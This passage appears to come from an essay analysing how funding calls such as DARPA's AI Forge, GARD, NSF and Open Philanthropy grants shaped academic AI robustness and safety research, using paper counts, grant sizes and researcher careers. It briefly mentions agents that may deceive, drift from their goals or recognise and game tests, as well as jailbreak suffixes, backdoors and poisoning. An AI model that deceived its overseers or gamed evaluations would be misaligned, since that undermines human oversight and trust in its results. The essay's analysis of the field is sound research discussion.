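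One of DARPA's main remedies, building models that recognise the limits of their competence and ask a person for help, is also better suited to mistakes than to wrong goals. Suppose a drone is trained to deliver supplies to soldiers who always mark their position with an orange panel, and it learns to fly to orange panels. One day the soldiers move on and leave the panel behind. The drone is 99% sure that it has found an orange panel, and it is right, so it has no reason to ask for help and drops the supplies in an empty field. To prevent this, the drone would have to be uncertain about what its operators want, and a good estimate of its own accuracy doesn't provide that uncertainty.

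DARPA also wants operators to be able to correct an agent "without degrading mission performance". Someone worried mainly about dangerous agents might accept a considerable loss of performance in return for control.

But some of the challenges read like alignment research in military language. DARPA tells researchers working on containing agents to assume that an agent may not be trustworthy, partly because it may have learned the wrong goals. It wants evaluators to probe for deception and "goal drift", and to estimate the risk of rare catastrophic failures. It also warns that capable agents may learn to recognise a test and game it. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call included many of the same problems.

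DARPA is offering money for alignment research under another name, but it doesn't require applicants to do any. A team could answer most of these challenges with a project about ordinary errors. Readers will learn more from the projects DARPA selects than from its vocabulary, particularly from whether those projects' tests include a case like the abandoned panel.

### Would nobody else pay?

DARPA justifies the programme by arguing that these challenges remain underfunded because they "lack immediate commercial payoff" and companies therefore do not focus on them. Matthew Marge, who manages AI Forge, went further in his slides for a conference in August, *Frontier AI for National Security*, where he wrote that "the market will not solve this organically" (Marge, 2026). Neither the slides nor the report includes a figure for what companies spend on these problems.

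The argument is strongest for shared benchmarks. Suppose a credible test of robustness would cost $1.5 million to develop and would save each of eight companies $500,000. The total saving is $4 million, but no company would pay for the test alone, since it would lose $1 million and help seven competitors. The government also has needs that few customers share, such as stopping an agent from carrying information between levels of classification. A backdoor that appears only in a particular military setting might never affect a commercial user.

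The argument is much less convincing for attacks on interactive systems, because any company that sells AI agents has a commercial reason to stop outsiders from tricking them. DARPA also presents the programme as good for business, telling AI companies on its programme page that they can gain credibility in national security and help shape the infrastructure for verifying AI systems. NSF says AI Forge is based on the principle that such research can speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies, and faster adoption means more sales. In the report's conclusion, DARPA makes the weaker and more believable claim that the advances are "not always immediately commercializable".

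Philanthropists also fund this work, so a lack of commercial payoff wouldn't prove that it is underfunded. AI Forge is a $40 million initiative, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Plans Research Talent Exchange With DOE’s Genesis Mission*. Coefficient Giving spent almost four times as much on technical AI safety in 2025 alone, and its call that year covered interpretability, control and attacks on models. DARPA's claim is probably true of military testing and certification, but doubtful for adversarial robustness as a whole.

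### One entry per university and 12 months to finish

The non-profit Riverside Research runs the competition. GovSignals, which operates the programme's online platform, explains the rules on its page *About AI Forge*. Each university may submit one abstract per cycle, on one challenge. The abstract can be up to five pages long and needs a letter of endorsement from the university's administration. If a university submits several, Riverside evaluates only the first valid one.

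Each university therefore makes the first selection itself and doesn't have to publish its criteria. Berkeley, which had several of Open Philanthropy's robustness grantees, gets one entry, as does Capitol Technology University. This spreads the opportunity widely but may exclude strong teams at universities that have several. Those researchers can still join another university's entry, since the rules don't limit how many abstracts may list someone as a co-investigator.

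A governing council, led by DARPA with NSF as co-lead, chooses which teams will present at a "Pitch Day" and then picks the winners. Each winning team gets 12 months for its project. In the first cycle, a project could cost at most $1.5 million, including overheads. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), the June request for information, had mentioned $750,000 to $3 million or more. The cap excludes computing costs, and Marge lists model credits and computing power among what AI companies are to contribute.

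Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead or co-lead a project, so a researcher on a work visa cannot. According to GovSignals, foreign nationals without permanent residency may take part, even as technical leads, but they need approval before the pitch phase.

DARPA and NSF expect winners to release their results under a permissive open-source licence, which lets attackers study the defences too. This is less of a drawback than it sounds, because researchers already test defences against white-box attacks, and a defence that depends on secrecy would be a poor basis for certifying a system.

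The 12-month limit probably influences the research more than any other rule. AI Forge's cap of $1.5 million a year matches the average for a military programme that funds basic research at universities. That programme's awards average about $7.5 million over five years, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Picks 20 University Teams for $150M MURI Awards*. NSF's 2023 programme allowed some projects four years.

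A professor can hardly recruit and train a new doctoral student for the project in only a year. The schedule favours teams that already have staff, software and early results, and universities that can sign contracts quickly. In June, DARPA asked universities whether they had ever completed a government subcontract within 30 days of selection. Benchmarks, new attacks and tools for existing models fit into a year fairly well. A new method of proof may not fit, and a study of slow poisoning over a system's whole working life will not, unless the researchers can speed it up in simulation.

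A 12-month deadline also encourages applicants to relabel existing work, since projects already under way are more likely to finish on time. That may be acceptable to DARPA if it mainly wants to extend existing research, but it makes the programme a weak way to draw people into a new subject.

Speed is a reasonable aim, because a four-year plan written around today's models may be out of date before it ends. Marge contrasts AI Forge's six-month cycles with "multi-year, rigid government procurement". DARPA plans to revise the 15 challenges every six months and to invite new abstracts about as often, so a losing team can try again soon. However, the challenge it prepared for may have changed by then, and DARPA will probably revise the challenges twice before a project that starts in late 2026 finishes. Academics therefore have little reason to build a long research programme around any one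 challenge.

### No named winners yet

By late August 2026 the first cycle had closed to applicants, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*, which listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results. If each institution had submitted one abstract, each challenge would have drawn between eight and nine on average. DARPA expected to make "several" awards a year. The whole $40 million would pay for only 26 projects at the first-cycle cap.

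In October the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, announced an agreement with NSF on AI Forge and other projects. The announcement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, gives the $40 million figure but not the share that will go to universities. Later that month, DARPA reported on its programme page that nearly 130 institutions had answered its request for information, but still named no winning team. NSF took about eight months to announce its first awards after its 2023 call, so a delay of under five months is not yet a sign of trouble.

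## Whether the calls changed what academics studied

AI Forge has no results yet, but academics have had years to respond to the earlier calls. The funders asked for different things, and some refused to fund what others wanted. For comparison, the table includes robustness grants that Open Philanthropy made directly, without a public call.

| Funding | Counted | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2015 | Systems that do what people want, through verification, validity, security and control | Making AI more capable |
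| DARPA's GARD, 2019 | Defences against whole classes of deceptive input, including poisoned data | General noise, privacy, ordinary cybersecurity, and methods that only detect attacks |
| Open Philanthropy's robustness grants, to 2023 | Mostly resistance to attack | No published exclusions |
| Open Philanthropy's alignment call, 2021 | Measuring risks, human feedback, interpretability and honesty | Anything outside those four, including most robustness research |
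| NSF, 2023 | Rare events, unfamiliar conditions and monitoring | Defence against adversaries, and safety that is mainly a side effect of better accuracy |
| SafeBench, 2024 | Benchmarks for robustness, monitoring, alignment and safety applications | Benchmarks that do not separate safety from general capability |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | Inputs that make a model competently break its rules, backdoors, and estimates of rare misbehaviour | Mistakes and misunderstandings, in the area on jailbreaks |
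| AI Forge, 2026 | Resistance to a thinking adversary | Wrong goals, which come under control |

A laboratory that chose its topics to match the funding calls would have studied attackers in 2019, rare road conditions in 2023, skilful rule-breaking in 2025 and attackers again in 2026.

### Three effects that look alike

A call can affect research in three ways. In redirection, people change topic because money is available. In selection, the funder picks people who already work on the topic, which gives them more money and students. In relabelling, people describe what they were doing anyway in the words of the call.

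Counting the papers that acknowledge a grant can overstate how much a call changed what academics studied. Suppose three professors each win a grant for defences against attack and publish a paper on the subject the next year. The first used to work on machine translation. The second had already written four papers on such defences and spent the grant on two students. The third had a nearly finished paper on noisy sensors and rewrote the introduction to mention attackers. All three acknowledge the funder, so all three papers are counted, though only the first professor moved to a new subject.

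If a call redirects researchers, the winners' papers should differ in subject from their earlier ones, and newcomers should enter the topic. If it selects researchers who already work on the topic, their subject stays the same but their output grows. This can still enlarge the field, because the extra students the call funds may stay in it. If researchers relabel existing work, the titles, abstracts and introductions change but the datasets and methods don't, and the same project may turn up under two calls whose exclusions contradict each other.

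The best test compares winners with rejected applicants of equal quality. Suppose ten winning laboratories published 20 papers on the topic in the three years before the award and 50 in the three years after, while ten rejected ones went from 20 to 44. The award then added about six papers, whereas looking only at the winners would put its effect at 30. Whether those six came from redirection or selection depends on who wrote them. DARPA, NSF and Open Philanthropy do not publish the proposals they reject, so outsiders cannot make this comparison for robustness. An economist with access to health research records has come close to making it in that field.

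### What it costs to move a scientist

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, mostly lets scientists propose their own topics. It also issues targeted calls, each setting aside roughly $2–3 million for a narrow subject such as brain tumours in children. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used these calls to estimate how much money it takes to change what a scientist works on.

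He looked at which calls each of about 140,000 potential applicants, all scientists, applied to. This gave him 20.2 million pairings of a scientist with a call, and the scientist applied in only about 5.5 of every 10,000.

For each pair he also measured how similar the call was to the scientist's earlier publications. The algorithm, which the National Library of Medicine uses to find related articles, scores two documents a and b as

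$$\text{Sim}(a,b)=\sum_j \frac{\lambda_{j,a}\,\lambda_{j,b}}{f_j}$$

Here λ rises with how often topic j appears in a document, and f is how common the topic is across all documents. A shared topic therefore counts for more if it is rare.

Whether scientists applied depended much more on how similar a call was to their past work than on how much money it offered. In a version of the model in Myers's online appendix that accounts for expected competition, a call one standard deviation more similar to a scientist's past work raised the chance of an application by 17.5 in 10,000, while a fund one standard deviation larger raised it by 4.1 in 10,000. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that the effect of being in the top 1% for similarity is about 100 times that of being at the 80th percentile.

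Dividing one effect by the other shows how much more funding it takes to change a research topic. According to the working paper's abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a one-standard-deviation change in topic requires a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. That implies an increase from about $330,000 to $1.3 million a year.

A standard deviation is a modest move. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Her average next project might be a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV, while a dengue vaccine trial in monkeys would be one standard deviation closer to her old work. Getting her to choose the DNA vaccine over the dengue trial takes the fourfold increase. In machine learning, a similar move might be from fooling image classifiers to fooling speech recognition. Moving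 from image classifiers to misalignment would be a much larger change.

*Scientist led or mission oriented?* (2019), Myers's summary for general readers, estimates that scientists would need to expect roughly $4 million to change 30% of what they do. Open Philanthropy's 15 robustness grants averaged about $374,000, less than a tenth of that. NSF's smaller awards went up to $800,000, and the first AI Forge projects up to $1.5 million. In the table, only the largest grants offered in 2025 reached Myers's figure.

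Myers also studied the effects of winning an award by comparing scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call, so the awards redirected some research. Both differences faded after four to five years.

The published paper also includes a result in favour of targeted calls. They seem to attract more productive scientists, and this selection effect may more than make up for the extra cost.

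### How far health research carries over

Switching research topics probably costs less in machine learning than in biomedicine. A single piece of biomedical equipment routinely costs more than $100,000, whereas a researcher who moves from image classifiers to language models can often keep the same computers, though they may need more of them.

Myers's measure also depends on a record of earlier publications, and only about a fifth of the applicants to targeted calls in his sample were new investigators. A doctoral student has no established subject to leave, so a grant that pays for students may reach people when they are still easy to steer. Open Philanthropy wanted its grant to Percy Liang to have this effect, which Myers's $4 million figure doesn't measure.

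The robustness calls were also less likely than the NIH's to redirect researchers. NIH staff told Myers that they used targeted calls to fill gaps in their portfolio, and one institute director spoke of opening up "relatively neglected" fields. Adversarial robustness was already heavily studied, as Hendrycks and colleagues noted in 2021, and a funder who offers money for a popular topic will get plenty of applicants who already work on it.

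Researchers can also raise a text-similarity score by relabelling their work. In the formula, a topic that appears in 1% of documents counts 50 times as much as one that appears in half of them, so borrowing a few rare terms makes a paper look much closer to a call. Scientists could not do this with papers already in print when the call came out, so Myers's estimate of the cost of switching is fairly safe, but his finding about the winners' later papers is less so. The Georgia Tech abstract, which borrows a sentence from NSF's call, would score as a close match whatever research followed.

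### Prizes and the growth of topics

Prizes may influence what scientists study more than their size suggests. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, studied nearly all recognised prizes worldwide and more than 11,000 topics in 19 disciplines. They matched each prizewinning topic with five others that had grown similarly over the previous decade, according to Physics World's *Scientific fields that are awarded prizes see subsequent research boon, finds study*. In the five to ten years after the prize, the prizewinning topics produced 40% more papers than their matches, attracted 37% more newcomers and kept 55% more of their scientists. Funding did not account for the difference. Growth was greater when a prize was specific to one discipline, rewarded recent research or came with money.

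The safety prizes had all three features, but most of the comparison with recognised prizes is loose. A recognised prize honours a finding that a committee already admires, and the committee may be good at spotting subjects that are about to grow, which matching on past growth does not rule out. In a contest such as SafeBench, people who may never have heard of one another submit new work, and the winners are too recent for a ten-year follow-up.

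### The boom came before the money

DARPA announced GARD in February 2019, and at least three of Open Philanthropy's robustness grants date from August 2021. Research takes a year or two to be published. If this money had drawn academics to adversarial examples, the number of papers on them should have turned upwards around 2020 or 2022.

Academic interest in adversarial machine learning rose before the calls. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, criticises newcomers for dating it from 2014, although researchers held a workshop on it at a leading conference in 2007 and an annual series had reached its tenth edition by 2017. The discovery of adversarial examples in deep networks revived interest. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) counts the attack and defence papers cited in surveys of AI security. Both counts stay low until about 2015, and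 attack papers outnumber defence papers from about 2016.

Carlini (2018) kept a list of every paper he could find on adversarial examples. It had passed 1,000 entries by November 2019, when he last updated his reading guide. GARD had been announced only nine months earlier, too recently to have paid for many of those papers. The list had 13,697 entries when it stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*, so it grew by an average of at most about 2,200 papers a year in between. A group at Waseda has continued it with an automatic classifier and found another 2,806 papers by 1 September 2026.

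These totals are less impressive when compared with the growth of AI research as a whole. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports that five leading AI conferences had 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, though one of the five did not meet in 2014. A topic could have grown nearly tenfold in that decade without gaining any share of the field. The totals are also too coarse to show whether growth changed pace in 2020 or 2022.

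Yearly paper counts do exist for one small part of the field, attacks on models that use tables of data. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review, shows papers rising steadily from 2018 to 2021 and then levelling off. If researchers had been responding to grants made in August 2021, the growth should have come after the grants. But no call singled out tabular data, so this is weak evidence about the rest of the field.

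GARD allows a sharper test, because DARPA paid for defences and barred its teams from developing new attacks to advance their research. If GARD had redirected the field, defence papers should have gained on attack papers. In the survey-based count, the gap in favour of attacks widened from 2017 to 2022 and was largest in 2021, when GARD was well under way. It narrowed afterwards, but surveys take years to pick up recent papers, so the narrowing may not be real. GARD clearly did not reverse the gap, though it could have kept it from growing even wider.

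This is unsurprising given the sums involved. By the early 2020s US civilian agencies were spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research, and several technology companies were each spending tens of billions on research and development, much of it unrelated to AI. NSF's $10 million a year for safe learning-enabled systems was less than 1% of the civilian agencies' total.

Open Philanthropy's 15 robustness grants come to about $1.9 million a year if spread over three years. On the rough assumption that a doctoral student costs $100,000 a year and writes two papers a year, the grants would pay for about 37 papers a year, under 2% of the roughly 2,200 that Carlini's list was gaining annually. The $10 million that the Pentagon requested for GARD in 2024 would pay for 200 papers, or 9%, if all of it had gone to students, but a good part went to companies and testing. Of all the calls, GARD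 had the best chance of noticeably changing the number of papers. The philanthropic grants could only have mattered through the particular people they supported.

### Five careers

Five of Open Philanthropy's robustness grantees left enough of a public record before their awards to show what they were already doing.

Aleksander Mądry published the standard form of adversarial training in 2017. He and Dimitris Tsipras then co-wrote a guide to testing defences with Carlini, Anish Athalye and others. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warned that other researchers quickly showed most proposed defences to be incorrect. David Wagner had been breaking such defences since at least 2017, and in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* Carlini recalls testing the 2018 defences with him and Athalye. Open Philanthropy later funded Mądry, Tsipras and Wagner to continue in the same field.

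Open Philanthropy may have helped train Aditi Raghunathan as a specialist before it funded her directly. Her 2018 paper with Liang on certified defences came out during his Open Philanthropy grant, which was partly for graduate students, and she later received two grants of her own. Comparing her work just before and after those two grants would miss any influence from the earlier one.

Liang is the academic most likely to have changed topics because of the funding. His 2015 robustness project involved no attacker, but he listed adversarial attacks first among the topics he proposed to Open Philanthropy in 2017, and he published on them within a year. He drew up the topics himself, but a funder with a known interest in advanced AI was paying for his time while he did, so it is hard to say how much of the choice was his. After the grant ended, he moved on to language models and helped create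 Cybench.

All five had therefore worked on some kind of robustness before these grants, which points to selection. But five people are very few. If a fraction q of all grantees had been on the topic already, the chance of finding five out of five in a random sample would be

$$q^5,\quad\text{which falls below 5\% only if } q<0.55$$

So the result is compatible with as many as 45% of grantees being newcomers. Raghunathan worked with Liang and Tsipras with Mądry, so it is fairer to count three groups than five people, which raises the figure to 63%. The sample also isn't random, because established researchers have long public records that make them easy to follow. If the calls did redirect research, the change would show up in the awards to less well-known researchers.

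The NSF awards fit the same pattern. Most of that programme's investigators already worked in the engineering fields that its compulsory sections suited. Different calls seem to have attracted different researchers more than they changed what researchers studied.

Several grantees later moved to language models. Zico Kolter worked on the suffixes that bypassed chatbots' safety training in 2023, Chaowei Xiao worked on JailBreakV, and Florian Tramèr worked on AgentDojo. No robustness grant had asked for this change of subject. These researchers already knew how to attack models, and chatbots were a much more interesting target.

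### How many safety papers there are

Researchers who have tried to measure the whole field reach very different totals, mainly because they disagree about whether robustness belongs in it.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed mostly peer-reviewed research from two large databases as they stood on 1 November 2023. They searched for papers on AI or machine learning whose title, abstract or keywords included a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed references from 11 influential papers. Of the 2,783 candidates they found, they kept the 383 whose stated motivation included a clear need for safe AI and whose results applied beyond a single narrow use.

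They then sorted the papers by type of risk. The largest group was about noise and outliers, which DARPA excluded from GARD, followed by poor monitoring, wrong specifications, and weak control over a system, a category that includes agents whose goals differ from what people want. Adversarial attacks ranked only sixth of eight. The smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, contained the work on agents that resist correction and on existential risk.

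Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude from their review that AI safety is much broader than preventing extinction, and that it continues ordinary safety engineering. But they searched for the term "robust", which made the review likely to find robustness papers. Their second filter, a paper's stated motivation, reduces this problem somewhat, but an author relabelling existing work as safety would change the stated motivation first. The review also left out most preprints and all forum posts, so it missed many of the places where misalignment researchers publish, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge.

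*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 forum post, takes nearly the opposite approach. It uses a language model to classify, by title and abstract, all 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences accepted from 2019 onwards. Of the four classes, only the one for frontier AI and misalignment counts as safety. Truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI form a separate class.

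| Year | Share counted as safety | Number counted as safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (two conferences) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

Adversarial robustness was the largest safety topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Over the whole period, there were 657 papers on interpretability, 457 on alignment training and 298 on adversarial robustness.

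The table counts only 31 papers from 2021 as safety, although adversarial robustness was one of the most popular subjects at these conferences that year. The classifier must have put nearly all the robustness papers outside the safety category. The table therefore cannot show how much robustness research there was or support the idea that robustness crowded out misalignment. It does show that very few papers of either kind met a strict definition of safety before 2023.

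The same project searched the papers for the names of safety organisations and funders. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, the Long-Term Future Fund in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a connection to an organisation on the project's list, compared with only 150 of 954 (16%) in 2026. The project may have missed about a tenth of the affiliations, and it counted only listed organisations, so a paper funded only by NSF or DARPA might not count as connected. Even so, most of the growth in safety papers after 2023 came where the specialist funders were not paying.

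Hundreds of machine learning researchers took up safety topics within three years, most of them apparently without a specialist grant. Either switching is much cheaper in this field than Myers estimated for biomedicine, or something other than grants made it worthwhile. The spread of chatbots gave researchers new systems to study, new failures to explain and a large audience. Some of the growth may also be relabelling, since a classifier that uses only titles and abstracts can count work as safety research because of how researchers chose to describe it.

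Older counts used wider definitions. For *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) searched for research on robustness, interpretability and reward learning, and the clusters it found contained more than 15,000 papers, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. ETO, a CSET project that tracks research, had staff label articles by hand and then trained a classifier to imitate them, according to its *How we define AI safety tools*. On that basis, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* calls the field fast-growing but still "a drop in the bucket". AI safety therefore has 383, 2,328 or more than 15,000 papers, depending on the count. The counts also differ in their periods and sources, but a critic and a defender of robustness funding could each choose a total that supports their case.

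### Relabelling the results

Laboratories can also relabel what they have achieved. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides general ability. They compared dozens of models' scores on each safety benchmark with the models' general knowledge and reasoning, and with the computing power used to train them. Scores on many of the benchmarks correlated closely with both.

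Suppose four models score 40, 50, 60 and 70 on general ability and 42, 51, 63 and 70 on a safety benchmark. The correlation is above 0.99, so a company can raise its safety score by training a larger model and announce the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing, and they want "safety" to mean research goals that are empirically separable from general progress.

NSF's exclusion of safety as a downstream effect and SafeBench's rule about capabilities were both meant to keep out work that improves safety only by making systems more capable. Those funders mostly had to rely on applicants' descriptions. Ren and colleagues offer a way to check, by measuring how closely a benchmark's scores correlate with general capabilities. A benchmark with a high correlation may still be useful, since a more capable car may hit fewer people, but the correlation suggests that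 a funder need not pay for the improvement.

### The dispute over the label

One complaint about robustness funding is that it paid for research that would have happened anyway. Open Philanthropy thought this fairly likely for some of the 2015 projects, and the popularity of adversarial robustness by 2021 also suggests it. The timing and the five careers give the complaint limited support. The usual reply, which Open Philanthropy also gave, is that the topic of a grant matters less than getting good academics to take safety seriously. Raghunathan's career is some evidence for this. But a funder who mainly wants to win academics over to safety should record whether they kept working on it, and Open Philanthropy has published no such figures for these grants.

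The other complaint is that robustness money shifted the meaning of "safety" away from misalignment. Ren and colleagues come closest to making this complaint in print, arguing that a loose definition lets people pass off ordinary progress as safety. People at Open Philanthropy had related doubts, as shown by Olsson's criticism of "overly literal" justifications and the competence criterion in the 2025 call. But Open Philanthropy's 2021 alignment call paid out far more than its robustness grants, and nobody has shown that a misalignment project went unfunded because a robustness project took its place. If the meaning of "safety" did shift, it did so mostly in publicity such as DARPA's.

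Defenders say that robustness helped establish AI safety in universities and trained people who later turned to language models. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote their 2021 list of problems for ordinary machine learning researchers with this in mind. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* gives an indirect argument for the same policy. It argues that people worried about existential risk escaped academia's faults by building an intellectual world of their own, but perhaps lost some of academia's strengths.

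Kolter, Xiao and Tramèr are the defenders' best examples, because skill at attacking image classifiers clearly helped with attacking chatbots. It isn't clear how much credit the grants deserve. Xiao had spent little of his by March 2024, and most of the growth in the conference counts came from outside the specialist funders. Defenders may say that the grants made the subject respectable and others then joined without being paid, while critics may say that those others would have joined anyway once chatbots were everywhere. Neither side can refute the other without data on which papers and people drew the newcomers in.

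Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reject the premise of both complaints. They argue that robustness was always part of safety, as it is for aircraft, and that public debate narrowed the idea of AI safety by tying it to existential risk. They think this framing shuts out researchers who care about safety but doubt the forecasts, though they say they do not want to belittle existential risk. Schmidt Sciences, which funded SafeBench, supported Kasirzadeh's part of the work.

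In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues describe how that narrower meaning spread. They examine how a community that brought together effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety developed and spread its ideas through online community-building, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. A talk notice from Princeton CITP adds that members of the community kept their influence over the debate by spreading through industry, universities and policy organisations. On this account, philanthropists used papers and prizes to bring their own idea of safety into academia, whereas the critics fear that academics brought theirs into philanthropy. Because the study is qualitative, it can show how such influence works but not how many researchers changed topic because of it.

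The history of the calls partly supports both sides. Robustness still covered misalignment in 2015, but Open Philanthropy's grants later narrowed it to resistance to attack, a change that ought to trouble people who worry about misalignment. The strict definition in the 2026 conference count excludes reliability from safety altogether, which troubles Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh. Not everyone concerned with advanced AI defines safety so strictly. *A genealogy of AI safety*, another forum post, sorts the field into 17 research directions and lists robustness under technical safety, alongside interpretability and AI control.

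*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defends the widest definition, which counts a project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. This would settle the dispute over robustness, since a defence for systems that read road signs and a study of deceptive agents would both qualify. It would also make relabelling harder to identify, because two researchers could run the same experiment on the same data and only the one with that aim would be doing safety research. A funding call gives the other a good reason to state the same aim.
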